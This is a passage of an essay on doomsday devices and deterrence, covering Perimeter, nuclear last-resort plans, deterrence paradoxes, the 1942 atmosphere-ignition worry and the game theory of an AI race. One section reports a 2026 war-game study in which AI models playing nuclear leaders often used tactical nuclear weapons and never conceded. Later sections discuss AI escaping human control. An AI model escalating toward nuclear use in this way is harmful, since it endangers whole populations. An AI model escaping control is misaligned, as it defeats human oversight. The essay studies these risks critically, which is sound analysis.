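In October 1993 Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, reported that the Soviet Union had built something like Kahn's machine and that Russia still ran it. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials corroborated key details. Other specialists at the time thought his claim unlikely but not impossible, according to The Independent. Later accounts agree that the system exists but disagree about how much of it is automatic.

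Its name is Perimeter, and some called it the Dead Hand. Its designers wanted to protect against decapitation, an attack that kills a country's leaders before they can order retaliation. Missiles in hardened silos are not much of a deterrent if nobody is left to fire them. The fullest public description is by the journalist Nicholas Thompson, who interviewed Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who had helped to build the system. Combining Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, with Blair gives roughly this sequence:

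1. In a crisis, a high official switches the system on. Blair describes the General Staff, the highest military body, sending part of the missiles' unlock codes to a radio bunker near Moscow.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. If they find any, the system checks its links to the General Staff's war room. If the links work and no further signs of attack appear for a while, probably 15 minutes to an hour, it assumes that somebody in authority is alive and shuts down.
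4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.
5. After a launch order, special command missiles fly over the missile fields and radio the order directly to the surviving weapons. The local crews need do nothing.

The Soviet military rehearsed the last step of a Perimeter launch on 13 November 1984. American intelligence saw two missiles go up 40 minutes apart and took the launches for an ordinary test. According to Blair, the second missile had left its silo on a launch order relayed by the first.

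Step four is the disputed one. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. Yarynich insisted that the people in the bunker could launch but did not have to, and said the high command had rejected several earlier designs that needed no humans. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, says that nobody outside knows how much freedom the operators would have. He cites Soviet documents showing that officials discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s, but that it lacked support among the leadership and the system never operated that way. Podvig admits that the record is sparse, but documents from the period are better evidence than recollections, and on this point they support Yarynich's account. The popular picture of a machine that would end the world by itself is therefore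 probably wrong.

The human may not be much of a safeguard, though. He might be a junior officer, alone underground, with every instrument indicating that the enemy has just killed everyone he knows. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do in that position, Yarynich couldn't say.

Outsiders also cannot check how well the system resists accidents. Podvig reports that the designers of Soviet nuclear command aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid impact. Nobody has shown that they met this target. RAND analysts list a false indication of attack from the Dead Hand as one of three main routes to an accidental nuclear war.

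### Why keep it secret?

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but doesn't disclose it, so the machine cannot deter an attack. The Soviet military also kept Perimeter secret, both from the Americans and from its own arms negotiators. George Shultz, the American secretary of state for most of the 1980s, told Thompson he had never heard of it.

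The Soviets kept Perimeter secret partly because their military feared the Americans would find a way to disable it. But Yarynich and another former official, Alexander Zheleznyakov, told Thompson that the system existed largely to restrain the Soviet leadership. From December 1983, American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could arrive within 10 to 15 minutes of appearing on Soviet radar. A leader who sees an alarm and expects to lose the ability to retaliate will want to fire at once, even though the alarm may be a flock of geese. If he knows that retaliation will follow even after his death, he can switch Perimeter on and wait, and a false alarm does no harm. Only the Soviet leaders had to know about the system for it to restrain them.

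The explanation comes mostly from two insiders talking decades later, one of whom was proud of his work. Podvig's research partly supports them, finding that Soviet procedures generally required leaders to wait for actual nuclear explosions before ordering retaliation. But that also means the leaders needed less restraining than Thompson's account suggests. Soviet officials did see the value of publicity. One proposal in the documents was to activate the automatic mode during a period of threat and notify the adversary, presumably to discourage an attack on the leadership.

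The United States solved the same problem mainly with people. From 1961 to 1990 it kept aircraft in the air at all times, with crews who could order a launch if the ground command centres were destroyed, and it told the Soviet Union about these flights. Blair adds that American commanders had standing authority to retaliate if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

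### Britain's letters and Israel's reported last resort

Each new British prime minister writes identical letters by hand to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the British government. A commander opens the letter only in that case, and officials destroy the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office. Former prime ministers and officials have described the practice openly, notably to the historian Peter Hennessy, so the evidence for it is good. The contents are secret, but the options usually listed are to retaliate, not to retaliate, to leave it to the commander's judgment, or to put the submarine under an ally's command.

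The letters make no commitment that an enemy can observe. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, told Hennessy that he would have given the order to fire if he had thought it necessary, but could never have forgiven himself if he had survived. Denis Healey, whom Harold Wilson had chosen to make the decision if Wilson died, later said that he would not have retaliated. An enemy planning an attack in Wilson's time could not have known this, so the threat could deter an attack even if nobody intended to carry it out.

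The evidence about Israel is much weaker. The "Samson Option" is a supposed plan to use nuclear weapons if the country faced destruction, named after the biblical hero who pulled down a temple on his enemies and himself. The journalist Seymour Hersh made the phrase famous with *The Samson Option* (1991), which relied heavily on anonymous sources. Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons or published a doctrine on when it would use them.

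The firmest testimony comes from Yitzhak Yaakov, a retired Israeli general, who told the historian Avner Cohen that during the crisis before the 1967 war he had planned to set off a nuclear device on a mountain in the Sinai desert if Israel was losing. The plan, code-named Samson, was meant to frighten Egypt and its allies into stopping, a much more limited aim than destroying everyone. Israel won within six days and never carried out the plan.

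An undeclared last resort can still deter, since neighbours who believe that Israel has the bomb can guess what it might do in defeat. Israel also fits Kahn's worry best, because a small country that expects annihilation if it loses has little reason to fear a catastrophe it would share with its attackers.

### Kavka's paradox

Callaghan's remark raises a philosophical problem that Gregory Kavka set out in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). Sincerely intending to retaliate against millions of innocent people may be the only way to prevent a terrible attack. But if the attack came anyway, retaliating would be wrong, because it would be mass killing that saved nobody.

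Suppose, for illustration, that an attack does 100 units of harm and retaliation would do 100 more. Without the intention to retaliate, the chance of an attack is 10 per cent, so the expected harm is 10. With it, the chance falls to 1 per cent, and the expected harm to 2 (1 per cent of 200). Anyone who wants to reduce the expected harm should therefore form the intention. But if the attack comes anyway, the same person is choosing between 100 units of harm and 200, and should not retaliate.

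Kavka concluded that it can be right to intend an act that it would be wrong to carry out. This contradicts the widely held principle that it is wrong to intend to do something one knows to be wrong. The principle normally works because the main effect of an intention is that the person goes on to act. A deterrent intention is unusual because it does good by making the act unnecessary.

He also concluded that a thoroughly good and rational person can't form the intention to retaliate, because such a person knows he would have no reason to carry it out. So if he ought to prevent the attack, it may be right for him to corrupt himself by becoming someone who would retaliate. He could also hand the decision to a less scrupulous person or to a machine. This gives a moral argument for something like Perimeter's automatic mode.

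In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez kept the traditional principle that intending to kill the innocent is wrong, even if the intention is conditional. They concluded that Western countries should give up nuclear deterrence, whatever followed. Their position is consistent, but it would require a government to accept a higher chance of attack on its own people.

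David Gauthier took the opposite view in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). He argued that if it was rational to adopt a plan to retaliate, it is rational to carry it out even after deterrence has failed, because the retaliation is part of what was the best available policy. But by then the policy's benefits are gone, and the retaliator would be killing millions to stick to a plan that had already failed.

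A government might also bluff by building the weapons and never meaning to use them, which was roughly Healey's position. This is hard for a whole country to do, because thousands of officers have to train as if the order might come, and a secret policy of not retaliating could leak. David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), thought that real governments could mostly avoid the problem. An enemy who sees a surviving arsenal has to allow for the possibility that someone will fire it in rage or confusion, whatever anybody now intends. Lewis's answer seems the best in practice. It doesn't remove the paradox, since somebody must still keep the arsenal ready, but a government that accepts it has much less reason to build machinery that guarantees retaliation.

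### Whether defeat is worse than annihilation

The strategies discussed so far are ways to threaten a catastrophe without wanting one. Some people during the Cold War, however, argued that nuclear war would be preferable to Soviet rule. The American slogan was "Better dead than red," which opponents of nuclear weapons reversed to "Better red than dead."

In 1958 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell and the American philosopher Sidney Hook debated in the magazine *The New Leader* whether the West should accept communist domination to avoid nuclear war. Russell wanted both sides to disarm under inspection. If the Soviet Union refused every reasonable agreement, he thought, the West should disarm alone, even if this led to communist domination, because tyranny, unlike extinction, eventually ends. Hook replied that survival was not the highest value and that people who would do anything to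 survive had already lost what made life worth living. He also denied that the West had to choose between war and surrender, since a readiness to fight would make both less likely.

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers took the choice more seriously in *The Future of Mankind*, also published in 1958. He considered total rule an evil of the same order as the bomb because it would leave survivors without a life worth living. In 1942, the physicist Arthur Compton had reportedly judged a Nazi victory a lesser evil than the destruction of humanity.

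Hook's second argument is much better than his first. A person may choose to die rather than live under a tyrant, but a government that risks extinction makes that choice for children, neutral countries and everyone who might have been born later. Many people who lived under Soviet rule thought their lives well worth living. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the kind of recovery that Russell had in mind and that extinction rules out. Jaspers has a better case against a tyranny that could never end.

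But people could support most Cold War nuclear policy without preferring death to communism. If a policy carries a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war and the alternative carries a 50 per cent chance of domination, someone can support the policy while believing that war would be forty times worse. The argument then depends on the two probabilities, which nobody knew. This was hard to see from the slogans because both outcomes were presented as certain.

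### The madman theory

A leader might get the benefits of a doomsday machine without building one, by seeming not to mind disaster. Enemies who believe this will assume he has a higher critical risk than a sane opponent, and may give way sooner.

The analyst Daniel Ellsberg explored this idea in a 1959 lecture in Boston, *The Political Uses of Madness*. His main example was Hitler, who won territory before 1939 partly because other governments feared he was mad enough to start a war. Hitler was then reckless enough to start one, so his case is a poor argument for the method. Ellsberg later said that he had not meant the lecture as advice for an American president.

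The name "madman theory" comes from the memoirs of H. R. Haldeman, Richard Nixon's chief of staff. Haldeman recalled Nixon saying he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to end the Vietnam War, including use nuclear weapons. In October 1969 Nixon ordered a worldwide nuclear alert. He kept it secret from the American public but meant Soviet intelligence to notice it, so that Moscow would press North Vietnam to make peace. Near the end of the alert, bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew patrols over the Arctic.

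Nixon's nuclear alert doesn't seem to have worked. Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri, in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003), found that the Soviet Union did not change its policy on Vietnam, and that the commanders who carried out the alert had not been told its purpose. Soviet leaders were also close to war with China that autumn, which gave them another possible explanation for the American bomber movements. The alert created a real danger of accidents, and it isn't clear that the Soviet leaders Nixon wanted to frighten understood what he was asking for.

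In *Crazy Like a Fox?*, the political scientist Roseanne McManus used news reports to measure leaders' reputations for madness and compared them with the outcomes of their disputes. A reputation for madness made other states more likely to challenge a leader. Once a crisis had begun, it helped in some circumstances and hurt in others. In *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), she argued that it helps most when a leader seems extreme about one issue but otherwise responds normally to consequences.

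That makes sense, because a threat works only if the target believes that giving in will bring safety, and a leader who seems mad on every issue can't convincingly promise that. Her results are only suggestive, since news reports are a rough measure of what governments privately believe, and leaders with such reputations may get into trouble for other reasons. Still, they give little support to the idea that acting crazy is a cheap substitute for military power.

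### Handing the decision to AI

An AI race could make automatic retaliation more attractive. Rendall and colleagues argue that faster military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and that some states might respond by delegating launch decisions to machines. Several governments have promised to keep humans in charge, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise. They think weaker states losing ground would find automation especially tempting, and they cite the Dead Hand as a precedent. If Podvig is right, that precedent is somewhat more reassuring, because the Soviet Union built most of the system but refused to fully automate it.

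Automation might also strengthen threats. Kenneth Payne of King's College London compared deploying a fully automatic weapon to throwing out the steering wheel in a game of Chicken. In *AI Arms and Influence*, an essay written before the current generation of AI models, he points out that this works only if the other driver sees it happen and hasn't thrown out his own. Kahn's two criminal codes fail for the same reason. Rendall and colleagues mention a more hopeful possibility, that AGI could let countries bind themselves to agreements as well as to threats.

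In *AI Arms and Influence*, a much longer study with the same title as his essay, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Random accidents sometimes made an action more violent than the player had chosen. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents escalated moves that were already extreme. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. But 21 games are few,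 and the deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effects. The instructions also gave the leaders personalities, one of them unpredictable, and the models were playing a game that somebody would win. The results are a good reason to keep these models away from launch decisions, but they are weak evidence about how a model would act if it had real weapons, or about what newer models would do.

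There is no public evidence that any AI developer or state has arranged for an AI system to act as a doomsday machine, causing a catastrophe automatically if a rival attacks or pulls ahead. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Companies that race despite the danger have no use for a device that makes disaster certain. It is harder to be sure that no government has such a system, because Perimeter was running for eight years before the public heard of it.

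## The 1942 fear of igniting the atmosphere and the race with Germany

In the summer of 1942, some of the physicists designing the first atomic bombs worried that they might build a doomsday machine by accident. An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium. Its heat might start fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in the surrounding air. If that fusion released enough heat to keep itself going, a single test in a desert could ignite the whole atmosphere.

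### Teller's question

In July 1942 Oppenheimer met a small group of theorists at Berkeley. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among them. They were discussing a hydrogen bomb, in which a fission bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until it fused. Teller asked what the same heat would do to air, which is mostly nitrogen. Two nitrogen nuclei release a lot of energy if they fuse.

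Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to take a train to Michigan to see his superior, Arthur Compton, at his lakeside holiday home. Bethe stayed behind and worked on the problem. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes the full text of a 1991 interview in which Bethe recalled finding it "incredibly unlikely" that two nitrogen nuclei would get close enough to react. Bethe thought he had soon convinced Teller, and Oppenheimer too when he got back.

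Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* puts the train journey in July 1943, but 1942 is more likely. Teller recalled in a Web of Stories interview that Compton treated the danger as one of the main arguments for giving the bomb's designers a separate laboratory, Los Alamos, which opened in the spring of 1943.

Bethe was right about nitrogen, but the same group made a serious mistake about fusion that summer. They thought an atomic bomb might ignite liquid deuterium very easily, but later found that it was very difficult, so their mistake was in the safe direction. Still, the theorists could not yet rule out igniting the atmosphere because nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024).

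### Why the air does not burn

Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at very high speed, which requires a very high temperature. Each fusion would release up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). For the reaction to spread, fusion would have to heat each new layer of air faster than the layer lost heat.

Most of the energy loss comes from electrons. Air this hot is a mixture of bare nuclei and loose electrons. The nuclei pass some of their energy to the electrons, which give off X-rays as they swerve past other nuclei. These X-rays escape because the surrounding air is transparent to them. The sun can sustain fusion because its radiation takes millions of years to get out.

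Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin put numbers on this in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602, in August 1946. They did not know the true fusion rate, so they deliberately overestimated it by assuming, roughly, that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would fuse. They then divided the energy lost by the energy gained and called the result the safety factor. If it is above 1, the fire dies out. It stayed above 1 at every temperature they considered, but just beyond 10 MeV it fell to about 1.6, which they found "disquieting", according to a passage Wiescher quotes in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*.

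That margin is thin, but 10 MeV corresponds to more than 100 billion degrees. Bethe (1946), writing for the public, put the air or water around an exploding bomb at about one million degrees. Even at the centre of an ordinary star, which he put at 20 million degrees, the most important reactions take millions of years.

A small pocket of extremely hot air would not be enough either, because the particles produced by fusion would fly out before they could heat it. According to the report's abstract, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints, the bomb would have to be larger than 1,000 cubic metres, whereas the plutonium core of the first bomb was about nine centimetres across. In a fireball as large as the reaction needed, X-rays would also collide with hot electrons and carry away still more of the electrons' energy. Physicists call this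 Compton scattering, after the same Arthur Compton.

The report's conclusion was more cautious than its abstract, citing "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" and calling for more work. The report was finished a year after the first nuclear test, though Konopinski had worked on the problem during the war. In October 1945 Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at that first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions were extrapolated further from known facts.

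Physicists made the missing measurements in the 1950s with a new accelerator at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Alexander Zucker, a young physicist who made them, recalled that for security reasons nobody told him directly why the measurements were needed. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen nuclei fused less readily than assumed in LA-602, so the real safety margin was wider.

### Compton's limit

Compton described the lakeside meeting in a 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*. Three years later the novelist Pearl Buck published a magazine article based on a conversation with him. She quoted him as saying it was better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. She also wrote that he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, but that the calculation came out slightly lower and the work went on.

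The famous figure of three in a million comes from Buck's article. Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist, repeated it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975. Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and wrote, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." LA-602 supports Bethe in one respect, because its safety factor is a ratio of losses to gains and does not measure probability. Nautilus notes that many of Buck's quotations match Compton's memoir almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place. Later writers, including Horgan, often give the limit as one in three million, which is nine times stricter.

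Bethe was right about the physics, but he had not always put it so strongly. Soon after the war, Time reported that he had told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". Something can be physically impossible while the people studying it are only nearly sure that it is. Compton had to decide how sure he needed to be, which was a sensible question even if nobody ever calculated the chance that Buck reported.

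If he did hold such a limit, it implies that he thought extinction would be far worse than Nazi rule. Suppose he thought that stopping the project would raise the chance of a Nazi victory by ten percentage points. Refusing any risk above three in a million would then mean that he considered extinction more than 33,000 times as bad as Nazi rule. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1942, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, a small number by the standards of that war. The limit looks less extreme if one also counts everyone who might have been born later.

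The scientists seem to have settled the matter among themselves. Daniel Ellsberg later looked into it and found no evidence that they had told the government's civilian leaders. In Germany, a cruder version of the worry did reach Hitler. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg would not say for certain that a chain reaction could be kept under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the thought that the earth might become a glowing star under his rule.

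Before the first test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, expected a quick flash. When the light lasted several seconds, he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

### A rival who had mostly given up

Compton weighed extinction against Nazi rule because he and his colleagues thought Germany might build the bomb first. Their fear was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered fission in 1938 and Germany had Heisenberg, one of the best physicists alive. Bethe thought the hydrogen bomb "a terrible thing" but worked on it anyway, because he assumed German scientists would have had the same idea.

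Germany largely gave up on a bomb during 1942. The army handed the research back to civilian scientists early that year, and in June Heisenberg told Speer that a bomb would take years. According to Nautilus, the German physicists doubted they could deliver one in time to affect the war, and the money went to the V-2 rocket instead. The physicists continued with a small reactor programme. A German bomb was therefore already unlikely when Oppenheimer boarded his train, though he had no way of knowing it.

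In November 1944, the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies through Europe, seized the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from them that Germany had no atomic bomb and was not close to building one. The Trinity test took place eight months later, ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

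Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, had joined only because he feared a German bomb. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned theirs, he resigned, but hardly anyone else did. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled that many colleagues wanted to see whether the bomb would work, and that others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan. Some feared for their careers, and he thought the majority were content to leave the moral questions to somebody else. He also remembered General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat was writing forty years later and had reasons to justify his choice, but the project did continue after the threat of a German bomb had gone.

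The original argument for accepting the project's risks depended on q, the chance of disaster if the Americans held back. After q fell sharply, most people on the project found new reasons to continue instead of reconsidering whether the risks were still justified. Some of those reasons were serious, as the war with Japan was killing people every day.

### The missile gap

The United States misjudged a rival again between 1957 and 1961. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, and a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead to another continent. Khrushchev boasted about his missiles, and American intelligence estimates allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap".

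The first American spy satellites began returning photographs in August 1960. By September 1961 the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 long-range missile launchers, and the true number was probably about four. The United States was ahead, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. This gave Khrushchev a strong reason to put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, so a race that the Americans had wrongly thought they were losing helped to cause the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

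Governments have reasons to overestimate a rival. Secrecy hides a rival's weakness as well as its strength, and an official who underestimates an enemy will be blamed more than one who overestimates it. Some critics suspect that American fears about China and AI are exaggerated in the same way. But governments can also underestimate a rival. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953, and the Soviet Union tested one the following month. It would therefore be wrong to discount every alarming estimate. Captured papers and satellite photographs corrected the two exaggerated estimates, but only after much of the money had been spent or committed.

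### What went wrong at Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The expected yield was six megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT) and the actual yield was 15, according to a note in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' reprint of Bethe's 1950 article on the hydrogen bomb. *Experiment in Annihilation*, a 1954 article reprinted by the Future of Life Institute, reported that radiation had poisoned several hundred people. They included the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

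The bomb's fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The designers expected neutrons to turn lithium-6 into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and treated lithium-7 as nearly inert. Their arithmetic was sound, but they left out the reaction in which very fast neutrons split lithium-7, producing tritium and another neutron. Over half the lithium was lithium-7, so the bomb had far more usable fuel than they thought.

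LA-602 had a gap of the same kind. Wiescher and Langanke point out that it did not consider that a bomb's neutrons would turn some nitrogen into radioactive carbon. Weapons tests eventually doubled the proportion of that carbon in the air. The omission made no difference to ignition, but nobody could be certain of that without noticing the omission.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg drew a general lesson in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When experts calculate that a disaster is nearly impossible, the remaining risk comes mostly from the chance that the calculation is wrong:

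P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose the physicists' argument in 1945 had a 99.9 per cent chance of being sound, and that if it was flawed, the chance of ignition was 1 per cent. Even if a sound argument meant no risk at all, the total risk would be ten in a million, more than three times Compton's limit. Few scientists can honestly claim to be much more than 99.9 per cent sure that a new and complicated argument contains no important mistake. A limit of three in a million therefore requires independent checks as well as a good calculation, such as Bethe's comparison with the stars and the later measurements at Oak Ridge.

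Bravo's yield was also easier to get wrong. Its designers were trying to predict the actual yield, so any omission would affect the result. Konopinski, Teller and Marvin were looking for an upper limit, and their exaggerated fusion rate left room for mistakes. An error as large as Bravo's, a factor of 2.5, would have exceeded their safety factor of 1.6 at 100 billion degrees, but at the temperatures that bombs actually produce in air, the margin was many powers of ten.

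### The numbers for AI

People who work on AI give much higher probabilities than Compton's. In the largest survey, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. It asked one group of them how likely future AI advances were to end in "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and another how likely this was to happen because humans could not control advanced AI.

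In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. It compared the forecasts of AI specialists with those of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. Two heads of AI companies have also given figures, Musk on Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2025 and Amodei at an Axios event that September.

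| Who | When | Outcome | Estimate | Multiple of Compton's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% (median) | about 17,000 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | The same, because humans could not control AI | 10% (median) | about 33,000 |
| AI specialists | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) | 10,000 |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) | about 1,300 |
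| Musk | 2025 | "Annihilation" | 20% | about 67,000 |
| Amodei | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | about 83,000 |

Even the superforecasters, the most sceptical group in the table, gave a figure more than a thousand times Compton's limit. But the figures refer to different outcomes. Humanity could survive and still be permanently disempowered, and Amodei's phrase could cover outcomes much less severe than extinction or disempowerment. All the figures also predate the AI models of 2026.

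The survey's results show how unreliable such numbers are. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI might cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet the researchers asked about losing control gave a median twice as high as those asked about AI causing these outcomes in any way. The two groups were different people, but AI Impacts had found the same pattern in 2022. Naming a specific way for things to go wrong probably made it easier to imagine. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers invited in 2023 took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer.

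The ignition calculation described a mechanism, the balance between heat gained and heat lost. Anyone with the training could check each step, and the main unknown was a fusion rate that an accelerator could measure. A survey of AI researchers, by contrast, records their beliefs, which often rest on quite different arguments. There is no agreed equation for how an AI system might escape control, and there are no earlier cases to show whether outcomes that people give a 5 per cent chance happen about one time in twenty.

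The surveys still have some value. A poll of the Berkeley theorists when Teller asked his question might also have put the chance of catastrophe at a few per cent, which would have been a good reason to stop and calculate. Bethe did the calculation, and the worry soon shrank to almost nothing. AI researchers may likewise have yet to find a reassuring argument. But Bethe could rely on air losing heat in a predictable way whatever anyone did. A capable AI system might respond to the measures meant to control it, and its developers keep changing its design.

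In May 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that AI developers calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, according to the Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence or risk it escaping human control*. He said it was not enough for companies to say "we feel good about it". PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that he calculated the probability at 90 per cent, and that he hopes an agreed method would create political pressure for companies to comply.

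The name is awkward because Bethe denied there had ever been such a probability. A Compton constant for superintelligence would also depend on assumptions about systems nobody has built, so the 90 per cent is no more trustworthy than those assumptions. Still, a company that published its calculation would have to reveal its assumptions, and critics could then challenge them one by one, which they can't do with a number given on a podcast.

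A rough estimate of the risk may be enough for some decisions. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether he should jump a rising bridge, saving five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. The family can refuse without knowing whether the true risk is 0.5 or 2 per cent. AI developers would reply that they offer far more than five minutes saved, and that if they stop, a worse developer will expose the same people to the risk.

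## A model in which a larger disaster does not slow the race

Developers who give that reply claim that nobody would be safer if they stopped. Game theorists have tried to work out when that claim is true, and their answers depend on which game they think the racers are playing.

### Which game the racers are playing

The four main candidates differ in whether a country should race when its rival holds back and whether it should race when its rival races.

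| Game | Best reply to a rival that holds back | Best reply to a rival that races |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Race | Race |
| **Chicken** | Race | Hold back |
| **Stag Hunt** | Hold back | Race |
| **Thin ice** | Hold back | Hold back |

People who think an AI treaty is hopeless usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a typical argument from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The institute warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and noted that Alibaba's head, Eddie Wu, had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

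Kluth prefers the game of Chicken as a model. Swerving in Chicken saves the driver, but a country that stops building AI can still be destroyed if its rival's system escapes control. Chicken therefore fits only if a second racer adds a lot to the danger the first has already created, for instance because each cuts safety testing to keep up with the other.

He hopes that the United States and China will switch to a Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Countries can't simply choose their game, because the game depends on what they stand to gain and lose. But a philosophy teacher argued in an August 2026 blog post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, that the two countries may already be in a Stag Hunt.

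Suppose that winning with a safe AI is worth W, that losing control does everyone harm D, and that neither country gains or loses if nobody builds. A country that builds alone gains on average only if the chance of losing control is below W / (W + D). This is Powell's formula for critical risk, with the loss from backing down set to zero because the rival backs down too. The limit is 10 per cent if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Above the limit, neither country wants to build as long as the other doesn't.

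W and D may look different to the people in charge. A reader of the post pointed out that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might see superintelligence as the difference between dying and living almost forever, which would make W enormous. Researchers and investors chasing fame and money may also care far more than the public does about who wins.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* answers the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that AGI is nothing like nuclear weapons. A country can own nuclear weapons without using them, but if AGI is as dangerous as its critics fear, "making it and 'firing' it are the same action", as the post quotes him. A country that keeps its promise not to build AGI has nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly breaks the same promise. Ash concluded that an agreement could work only if the chance of catastrophe was well above 50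 per cent. That figure is right only if catastrophe is no worse than victory is good, which few people believe. His worry about secrecy is harder to dismiss, because in a Stag Hunt each side should race if it expects the other to.

Katja Grace, who ran the surveys of AI researchers for AI Impacts, compared AI developers in TIME in 2023 to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully. But one person reasons that, although sprinting might break the ice, Bob might sprint anyway and would be less careful. Grace thought that the best move for each person might be to go slowly, whatever the others did, because the winner of a reckless AI race may be the AI. She said this depends on how much safety a slower pace buys, how much danger each extra sprinter adds and how bad it is to come second. A model can show what follows from assumptions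 about these facts, but it can't establish them.

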